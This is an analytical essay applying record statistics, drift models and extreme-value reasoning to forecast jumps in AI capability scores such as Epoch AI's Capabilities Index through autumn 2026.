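If the number of attempts grows by a constant factor a per step, the latest step's share of all attempts so far tends to 1/(1 + 1/a + 1/a² + ...) = 1 − 1/a. This share is also the probability that the step sets a record, so records keep arriving at a steady rate. If attempts double at each step, half of all steps set a record in the long run.

The same formula applies to the worst AI incident on record, with each incident counted as an attempt. If the true number of incidents kept growing by 50% a year, as the number of reports did from 2022 to 2024, a new worst incident would occur in about one year in three, even if the distribution of severity never changed.

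Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between one Olympics and the next. That implies a record in 7% of Games for each event, or about one every 54 years. Far more records than that were set, so population growth alone could not explain them.

Berdahl and colleagues tested Yang's model on 171 series containing 5,278 records. If the number of attempts grows exponentially at a steady rate, the waits between records should follow an exponential distribution. The data clearly contradicted this in about 35% of the series. In the rest, the fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, and the researchers concluded that other causes also contributed. Passing the test was weak support for Yang's model, because some of the series had only about ten records and a steady rate of records can have other causes.

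### A rising trend

One such cause is improvement. The statisticians Ballerini and Resnick introduced the linear drift model in the 1980s to describe improving athletes. In this model, observation n equals cn plus i.i.d. noise, where the drift c is the improvement per step.

The record rate is easy to calculate if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale b, so that it stays below y with probability F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/b)). The chance that observation n stays below x is then

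F(x − cn) = exp(−e^(cn/b) · e^(−x/b)) = F(x)^(e^(cn/b))

The largest of k independent draws from F stays below x with probability F(x)^k. An observation with drift therefore behaves exactly like the best of e^(cn/b) attempts without drift. The number of equivalent attempts grows by a factor of e^(c/b) per step, and putting this factor into Yang's formula gives a long-run record rate of

1 − e^(−c/b)

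The record rate settles at 9.5% if the drift per step is a tenth of the noise scale, and at 63% if the two are equal.

This derivation also shows that a steady flow of records isn't enough to tell whether methods are improving or the number of attempts is growing. With Gumbel noise, the sizes of the records don't help either, because the best result of each step has the same distribution in both cases. If the number of attempts doubles each year, the best result rises by an average of 0.69b a year, even though the typical attempt is no better than before. An upward trend in the best AI scores could likewise come from better training methods, more companies training more models, or both.

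Borovkov and Pfeifer state a more general result in *On Record Indices and Record Times*. For essentially any list of record probabilities, some sequence of attempt counts reproduces the list exactly. Erdil and Sevilla regard this flexibility as a weakness, because an analyst who can freely choose both the tail and the number of attempts can fit any series of records, so the model explains little. I agree, unless the analyst has a separate count of the attempts, as Yang did for the Olympics.

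It also helps to look at results that were not records, because more attempts alone should leave the typical result unchanged, whereas better methods should improve it. Berdahl and colleagues use the New York City Marathon to show how much a list of records can leave out. The course record fell by 15% in the race's first five years and by only about 5% in the next forty. After 1983, the times of the top 100 finishers became slower on average and more spread out, which cannot be seen from the records alone.

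Krug finds that the number of records also grows faster than in an unchanging series if the spread of results grows as a power of time. The effect is strongest for bounded distributions and weakest for power laws, where the expected number of records still grows only in proportion to ln n.

### Drift with other kinds of noise

Franke and colleagues explain that drift leads to a steady record rate whenever the noise has a finite mean. If the noise has a power-law tail with alpha below 1, its extremes eventually outgrow any linear trend, and records become increasingly rare despite the drift.

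The tail also affects how soon a small drift becomes visible. Without drift, the chance of a record at the nth observation is 1/n. Franke and colleagues calculate that drift raises this chance by an amount that grows with n for bounded noise, stays constant for exponential noise and shrinks for power-law noise. For normally distributed noise, the amount grows very slowly, and a drift of 1% of the standard deviation per year raises the chance of a record in the fiftieth year from 2% to about 3%. They report that this simple model accounts well for the number of record temperatures at European and American weather stations.

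Drift is hard to detect in a short series. With Gumbel noise and an upward drift of a tenth of the noise's scale per observation, ten observations produce 3.3 records on average, compared with 2.9 without drift. Over 100 observations, the average is 12.3, compared with 5.2 without drift.

Drift can also make records depend on one another. They remain independent if the number of attempts grows or the noise is Gumbel. With drift and other kinds of noise, according to Wergen, a record makes another at the next step less likely if the noise has a thinner tail than an exponential, and more likely if the tail is heavier. Wergen describes a test for heavy tails based on this effect. The analyst shuffles the data, adds an artificial drift and checks whether records tend to follow one another. The test can work with fewer than 64 observations, although at the time of the review nobody had compared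 it thoroughly with the standard methods.

The drift model still assumes independent noise at each step, while AI developers build each system on earlier ones. A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, may be a closer match. In a symmetric random walk, the chance of a record at step 100 is about 6%, but it is 50% if there was a record at step 99, according to *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011). Even without a trend, records can therefore cluster and occur far more often than the 1/n law predicts.

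### Records broken by a wide margin

In June 2021 a heatwave in the northwestern United States and Canada broke local temperature records by as much as 5 °C. Climate scientists call such events record-shattering. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (Fischer, Sippel and Knutti, 2021) used climate models to find that their probability depends on how fast the climate is warming rather than on how warm it already is. Week-long heat extremes that beat the record by at least three standard deviations are nearly impossible without warming. With high emissions, they are two to seven times as likely in 2021–2050 as in the previous three decades, and three to 21 times as likely in 2051–2080.

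The drift model shows why the rate matters. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, derive the long-run chance that an observation beats the old record by more than a margin δ. For Gumbel noise it is

1 / (1 + e^(δ/b) / (e^(c/b) − 1))

The formula contains the drift c but not the level the series has reached. The table applies the model to the 100th observation and to a series whose drift has stopped.

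| Drift per step | Chance of any record | Chance of beating the record by more than 3b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.1b | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2b | 18% | 1.1% |
| 0.1b for 100 steps, then none for 30 | 2.5% | 0.13% |

Doubling the drift roughly doubles the chance of breaking the record by a wide margin. When the drift stops, that chance falls by about three-quarters within 30 steps, even though the level does not fall. Similarly, Erich Fischer, who led the 2021 study, told Allen (2021), in *Rapidly increasing chance of record-shattering heat extremes*, that the probability of such extremes would decline again within a few decades if temperatures stabilised.

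Projections of ordinary heat records show the same pattern. Fischer, Bador and colleagues report that all-time daily heat records on land were about four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would be in a stable climate. In model projections for the end of the century, that ratio is 15.7 with high emissions but only 2.9 with deep emission cuts, where the planet would be warmer than today but no longer warming quickly.

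Fischer, Bador and colleagues find that warming changes the chance of record-shattering events more when the distribution's tail is bounded than when it is heavy. A record broken by a wide margin is therefore good evidence of a trend only if the noise is known to have a thin tail, since power-law noise produces wide margins even without a trend.

Tandon (2021), in *Climate change will drive rise in ‘record-shattering’ heat extremes*, reports that the most notable cases in the 2021 study came after decades in which records had barely moved. Chance can keep observations low while the underlying trend continues, so that the old record is no longer far above ordinary values. The next unusually high value then beats it by a wide margin. The climate scientist Friederike Otto told Tandon that a strong warming trend could produce such events without any non-linear feedback. A plateau in AI scores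 followed by a jump could likewise result from chance variation around a continuing trend.

A quiet period is therefore ambiguous for forecasters. In *Where is the probability of the next record-shattering extreme highest?*, Fischer, Huser and colleagues (2025) argue that places with little recent warming often deserve particular attention, because natural variability may have masked the trend there. Their largest source of uncertainty is separating the trend from that variability.

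## Records on AI benchmarks

Few AI benchmarks have a history long enough to test these models. Erdil and Sevilla, then at Epoch AI, found that even the most contested benchmarks in their data had seen only about 13 improvements on the first result. They therefore developed their forecasting method on speedrunning, a hobby with many more records, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible.

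### Speedrunning

Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on the site speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records, where a category is a game played under one agreed set of rules. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records up to October 2022. In almost all of them the improvements shrink as records accumulate, and they shrink in a regular way. If R(t) is the t-th record time in a category, the model is

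ln ln[R(t)/R(t+1)] = a + b ln t + ε

The inner logarithm nearly equals the fractional improvement, so a 1% improvement gives about 0.01. Because the error ε is normally distributed, the typical improvement is e^a times t^b, where t is the number of records so far. Erdil and Sevilla call this power-law decay, meaning that improvements shrink over time, not that their sizes have a power-law tail.

This is a random-effects model, in which each category has its own a and b, but these are assumed to come from normal distributions shared by all categories. This helps when a game has few records, because its estimates also use data from the other games.

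The value of b averages −0.93 when fitted to the first 50 records of every category. The typical improvement is about 8% after the first record, 1% after the tenth and 0.2% after the 49th. If b is below −1, future improvements add up to a finite total and record times approach a floor above zero, but if b is −1 or higher, there is no such floor. The speedrunning estimates are too close to −1 to tell which case applies.

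To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the other 1,481 improvements. Its forecasts missed by 0.59% on average, compared with 0.77% for a baseline that predicted no improvement. On an error measure that weights large misses more heavily, the model did only slightly better than the baseline, at 3.20% compared with 3.33%, because a few very large improvements dominate that measure and every model missed them. The model therefore improves on the baseline mainly in forecasting ordinary improvements.

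Some categories also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress. Erdil and Sevilla left these trend breaks out of the model because only a few of the 25 series contained one and none seemed to contain two.

### The next record on a benchmark

For AI, Erdil and Sevilla collected results from the website Papers with Code up to November 2021. The data cover 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, all scored as accuracy, precision or error between 0% and 100%. They converted each score to an error rate R and measured improvements in log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], which stretches the scale near both ends. The rest of the model stayed the same:

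ln(log-odds of R(t) − log-odds of R(t+1)) = a + b ln t + ε

The fit gave an average *a* of −1.55 and a *b* of −0.57. A 20% error rate would typically fall to 16.8% if the improvement were the benchmark's first, and to 19.1% if it were the tenth.

Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and used a model to forecast it from the rest. The forecasts had an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no improvement. That baseline is easy to beat because every held-back result was a record, so "no improvement" was wrong each time. The model forecasts the size of the next record but not when it will come.

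An alternative version, in which improvements shrink exponentially, by a constant factor per record, had an error of 17.3%. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that returns were diminishing but that they could not tell from their data which kind of decay was right. With an average of 3.8 usable improvements per benchmark, the two curves are hard to tell apart.

For forecasting jumps, the spread around the curve matters more than the curve. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm, so a 95% interval for the next improvement spans a factor of e⁴, or about 54. The chance of an improvement at least e² (about 7.4) times the median is roughly 2%, and about 2% of the model's actual errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla give the rule of thumb that improvements ten times the recent size happen at most about once in fifty. The fitted spread implies a similar figure, 1.6%, for a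 factor of exactly ten.

These step sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but is not a power law. The one-in-fifty figure is well supported, because 1,552 improvements should include about 30 such cases. The same distribution gives an improvement a hundred times the recent size a probability of about 1 in 100,000, but the dataset is too small to check that estimate.

### Repeated draws and growing attempts

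A simpler theory of progress treats attempts as i.i.d. draws. Under this theory, waits between records should grow by a factor of about e each time, as Erdil and Sevilla's proof in the previous section shows. They rejected the theory because the waits in both datasets were constant or grew slowly. They thought a statistical test was unnecessary because the pattern was clear from looking at the series.

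The sizes of the improvements would not have refuted the theory, because repeated draws produce exactly the shrinking steps of the speedrunning model when b equals −1 and the logarithms of the finishing times follow a Gumbel distribution.

*Recipes and Economic Growth*, a 2021 paper by the economist Charles I. Jones, offers an answer to the timing problem. N known recipes can form 2^N subsets, so each new recipe doubles the number of combinations to try. Attempts then grow exponentially as recipes accumulate one by one, and records arrive at a steady rate. Erdil and Sevilla's objection that a model can fit any series if the number of attempts is chosen freely still applies, because nobody has counted the combinations that AI researchers have in effect searched.

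### The room that was left in 2021

The estimate of b for benchmarks, about −0.5, was well above −1. Erdil and Sevilla took this to mean that AI systems were far from the lowest possible error rates, and expected progress to slow only as systems approached them. They described this evidence as weak, but scores did keep rising until many benchmarks had no room left for improvement. Epoch AI's index still includes several tests from that period, such as the language test HellaSwag and the general-knowledge test MMLU, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* counts them among the old benchmarks that no longer distinguish good models from one another.

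Scores on newer and much harder tests have also approached the maximum within months. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September the model scored 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

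"Far from saturation" accurately described the error rates in 2021 but poorly predicted how long the benchmarks would last. The model measures progress by the number of records and does not include dates, so it could not have predicted that scores on a test would rise from under 10% to 98% in less than a year.

The log-odds scale also stops being useful near 100%. The step from 75% to 88% on Tier 4 is 0.9 units, the step from 88% to 98% is 1.9, and a further step to 99.9% would be 3.0. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds. If the series were continued today, a handful of questions would produce very large jumps.

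### Nineteen records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids part of this problem by adding harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. It also resembles the scale of Erdil and Sevilla. Under its S-shaped curve, the log-odds of a model's expected score on a benchmark equal s(C − D), so a gain of one ECI point raises the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount at any capability level.

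Epoch AI published scores for 230 models as they stood on 1 September 2026. The table lists every model that beat all earlier ones, with its gain over the previous record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 24 Feb 2023 | 109.71 | 101.7–114.1 | first |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 | 16.48 |
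| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.64 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.96 |
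| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.33 |
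| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.77 |

The index has 19 records among the 210 models released up to Claude Fable 5. The 1/n law predicts 5.9, with a standard deviation of about 2, and puts the probability of 19 or more below 1 in 100,000. Most of the excess comes from models released after the day o1-mini came out, by which point the index contained 90 models. Of the next 120, 12 set records, while the 1/n law predicts fewer than one.

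Counting the releases differently would barely change this, because the expected number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of releases. Leaving out the many small models among the 210 that nobody expected to lead would lower the expected number only slightly, and even a million i.i.d. releases would produce only about 14 records.

The waits between records also shortened, which is inconsistent with an unchanging process. The first six records after o1-mini took an average of 65 days each, and the next six took an average of 41.

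Ordinary releases have improved along with the records, so the records are not a few lucky results among many similar releases. The table of scores has 17 models from July and August 2026, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scores 145.2. No model released before o3, in April 2025, scored that high. Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, which favours strong ones, but this selection is unlikely to account for a shift of this size.

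Growth in the number of attempts behind each release is harder to rule out. Suppose each model is the best of many unseen attempts inside a company, all drawn from one fixed distribution. For Yang's formula to yield 19 records in 210 releases, the number of attempts per release would have to grow by a little over 8% from each release to the next, or about 15-million-fold over the whole series. No company has increased the number of models it trains by that much. But in Jones's account, 24 new ideas would be enough, because 2^24 is about 17 million. This makes his account hard to refute. The forecast is the same whether those ideas count as more attempts or as better methods.

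### The size of the next gain

The 12 gains from o1-mini (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) average 2.15 points. The simplest forecast assumes that gains follow an exponential distribution with this mean. The chance that a gain is 5 points or more is then e^(−5/2.15), or about 10%. The chance of a gain of 10 or more, which is over eight months of progress at the recent pace, is about 1%. Only one of the 12 gains, o1's, exceeded 5 points, compared with 1.2 expected under this distribution.

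Twelve values give only a rough estimate of the mean. Its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.2 points, so the chance of a gain of at least 5 points could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, and the chance of at least 10 points from 0.05% to 9%. Averaging over the plausible means, as Padoan and Rizzelli recommend, gives a 12% chance of at least 5 points and a 2% chance of at least 10. Compared with using a single estimate of the mean, this barely changes the chance of the smaller gain but doubles the chance of the larger one.

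The estimates also depend on where the series starts. A series that begins with o1-mini leaves out the 6.6 points by which o1-mini beat the old record. Including them raises the mean gain to 2.5 points and the chance of a gain of at least 5 points to about 14%. The reason to start there is that o1-mini and o1-preview were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and progress sped up after them. But a forecaster who leaves out the jump that began each new era will underestimate future jumps.

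GPT-4's gain of 16.5 points is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 because it had little data on them. GPT-4's only predecessors in the index are therefore the LLaMA models released the month before. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and a later version of it scores 113, three points above LLaMA-65B, so GPT-4's real lead was probably smaller than 16.5 points, though still far larger than any since. Under an exponential tail with the mean of 2.5 points, the probability of a gain of at least 16.5 points is about 1 in 700.

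The exponential shape is an assumption. The next table compares it with two generalized Pareto distributions that have the same mean of 2.15 points and a shape parameter, xi, of −0.3 or 0.3. The standard error of xi estimated from 12 values is also about 0.3.

| Size of gain | Bounded tail (ξ = −0.3) | Exponential (ξ = 0) | Power-law tail (ξ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 8% | 10% | 10% |
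| 10 points or more | impossible | 1 in 100 | 1 in 39 |
| 20 points or more | impossible | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 210 |

The exponential, power-law and bounded curves give similar probabilities for a gain of 5 points, where the data provide some guidance. For a gain of 20 points, the exponential and power-law probabilities differ by a factor of about 50. The observed gains vary less in size than gains from an exponential distribution typically would, and they are about seven times as probable under the bounded curve as under the power law. This is mild evidence for the bounded curve over the power law, and it comes from a series that starts just after a large jump.

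The gains also show little of the shrinkage that Erdil and Sevilla found on single benchmarks. With their value of b, the last six of the 12 gains should be about half as large as the first six, but they averaged 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the first six. This is perhaps because models approach the ceiling of a single benchmark, while the index keeps gaining new tests. Still, twelve gains with so much scatter cannot rule out moderate shrinkage.

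### The records after June 2026

No model in the September table beat Claude Fable 5, but several have since. By late October, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from Lee's 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, although neither model had changed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The same source listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 169. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and set a record of 174, five points above Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

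On the most recent of these scores, the series after Claude Fable 5 is 162.5, 166, 169 and 174, with gains of roughly 3.5, 3 and 5 points. The exponential fit gives a 27% chance that at least one of three gains reaches 5 points, so a gain of that size is unremarkable. Refitting with all 15 gains raises the mean gain from 2.15 to about 2.5 points, and the chance that any one gain reaches 5 points from 10% to 13%.

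Missing records, revised scores and rounding can easily distort this check. Claude Fable 5.1 set a record between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which divides a 6.5-point gain into two ordinary ones. Someone who knew only the best-known models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, would see gains of 6.5 and 5 points. The exponential fit gives two such gains in a row a 1% chance, so they would look like good evidence of a change. Combining Lee's 166 for Astra with the later 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 would give an 8-point gain, but three of those points come from the revision of Astra's score. Because the scores are rounded, the 5-point gain could be anything from 4 to 6 points.

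Epoch AI forecasts the record score on a given date instead of the size of the next jump. It fits a straight line to the 13 record-holding reasoning models, repeats the fit on 500 resampled versions of the scores, and adds the scatter of models around the line. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches about 168 on 9 November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval, about six points above the line, which is equivalent to being about five months ahead of it. With three records since June, the chance that at least one would reach the top 5% of its forecast range was about 14%. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's contributions to AI research are speeding up progress, and call the score "just one data point".

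### Errors in the scores

Most of the 12 gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, about three times the average gain. Only o1's interval lies entirely above that of the record it beat.

Records with the smallest margins are the most likely to be lost when scores are re-estimated. If o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro fell just below their predecessors, the series would lose two records, the mean gain would rise from 2.15 to 2.6 points, and the chance of a gain of at least 5 points would rise from 10% to 14%. Revisions of this size do happen. Claude Fable 5's score was 161.0 in an earlier set of Epoch AI scores and 162.5 in September. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

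Overlapping intervals exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better, because the two scores share some of their error. In November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower in October. They put the probability at 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, whose rounded score is the same as Astra's. The order of the records is therefore more certain than the size of the gaps. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, which is half a typical gain.

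The errors are likely to grow at the top of the scale, where the next record will be. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of the index, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. Perfect scores make the problem worse, because a model that answers everything correctly could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends on how the analyst trims such scores to just under 100%. Unless harder benchmarks arrive first, that choice alone could produce a jump of several points.

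## Breaks in the trend of AI capability, and the scale they are measured on

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of how to measure one. In the example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

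### Jumps in 38 technology trends

By the last substantial update to its study in 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends, from ship size to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 jumps that were at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, 39 of which were more than 100 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed.

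Many of the jumps are based on limited data. AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Fourteen of the robust jumps were larger than 100 years. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend produced one of these large, robust jumps.

That rate is at most a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The true rate could still be higher, since the group did not search the whole history of every trend and may have missed some jumps.

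It is also unclear from the historical data whether to apply AI Impacts' rate per data point or its rate per year to AI. The yearly rate is about 0.1% for each trend. The ECI had nine records in the year to 9 November 2026, so the rate per data point implies a 12% chance of a large, robust jump in such a year, over a hundred times the yearly rate. The older technologies typically went years between data points, while AI companies set records every few weeks.

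AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI cases. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. But AI now advances so fast that a ten-year jump on the ECI would take a gain of 140 points, more than twice the distance from LLaMA-65B in 2023 to Claude Fable 5.2. The absence of such jumps is therefore weak evidence about jumps of six months or a year, which would already upset most AI forecasts.

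The count also depends on which curve the analyst extends. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped at least ten years ahead of the trend eleven times when measured against straight lines and exponentials, but never when measured against a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage and displacement, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

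After some jumps, progress stayed faster than before. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft was 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed in 1956, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. The record temperature for superconductors also rose about 14 times as fast after a jump in 1987.

### A faster trend since 2024

AI progress appears to have changed pace in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The simplest was a straight line. Others bent upwards gradually, one was a hyperbola, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

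A curve with more parameters always fits old data at least as well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest few data points, predicted all later points, then added one observation and repeated. The main test was the average prediction error over the following six months.

The two separate lines performed best on three of the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI and other models gain 6.

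A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests that this test, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, differs from the work that companies have recently trained models to do. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

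There is strong evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence for the form of the change. On individual measures, several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and these curves give very different forecasts a few years ahead. The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones that September.

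### A single jump or a new slope

On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models. If a forecaster had kept extending the older line, the jump alone would have made every later forecast 4.7 points too low. The reasoning line was also steeper, which would have added another 7.8 points of error each year. After about seven months, the difference in slope would have contributed more error than the jump.

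By 9 November 2026 the older line had reached 146, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The original jump accounts for about 5 points of that 28-point error, and the steeper slope for about 17. The other 6 are how far Fable 5.2 scored above the newer line.

A change of slope makes a tail fit similarly unreliable. The four record gains between GPT-4 and o1-mini averaged just under one ECI point. An exponential distribution with that mean gives about a 1 in 190 chance that a gain will be 5 points or more, while one fitted to the twelve gains after o1-mini gives a 1 in 10 chance. The change of slope made all the earlier gains a poor guide to later ones, whereas a single jump would have added one large value to the data and left the other gains as they were.

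It takes time to tell the two apart. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval was about 5 points above the trend line in June 2026 and about 6 points above it by November. If the pace had doubled in June, a typical record would have taken about five months to rise above that interval.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasters faced this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

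Some early comparisons found little difference between these two models. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks. The gap became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench. A jump in capability can therefore stay hidden until someone builds a test hard enough to reveal it.

It is less certain whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search and, as with the Olympic records, either more attempts or greater ability could produce such a rise. On curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor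 flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic also measured general capability with its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The line it fitted to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it.

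One explanation is that Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models. The jump would then be a one-off gain from size, and progress would continue at the old rate from a higher level. The alternative is that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Anthropic credited human research but gave no details.

Its estimates of the new rate are very uncertain because they depend on where the break is placed. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself.

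Opus 4.7's return to the old line fits the first explanation, but the summer's releases are better evidence, because nine days was far too short for Mythos Preview to have sped up work on the next model. On Epoch AI's public scores, the Opus series gained 6.6 points between Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 5 in July, or 14 points a year (18 if measured from Opus 4.5). Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only half a point above the line for record-setting models. Claude Mythos 5 came out the same month and, according to Epoch AI, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview's cybersecurity results. So until July, a one-off gain from a larger model explained most of the public results.

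### The models of autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line. Its lead is almost the same, at 5.6 points, when measured against a trend of 14 points a year that starts from Claude Fable 5.

That estimate depends on the starting point. AI Impacts' rule starts from the last data point before the jump, which was GPT-6 Astra in September. Lee gave Astra's score as 166, and a trend from there reaches about 168 by 9 November, which again puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead. But Epoch AI revised Astra's score to 169 before Fable 5.2 came out, which reduces the lead to two or three months. An error of one point in either score would change the lead by almost a month.

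If the pace had doubled in June, the record would have reached about 174 by November. One unusually strong model could have produced the same score without any change in pace. However, Hong lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so Fable 5.2 is not an isolated case.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also points to a faster trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what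 METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate in detail.

The public scores roughly agree with it. Anthropic's best public model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. But Sonnet 4.5 was five points below Epoch AI's line for record-setting models, so part of that later gain came from catching up with competitors. A company can double its pace for a year this way without changing the trend in records.

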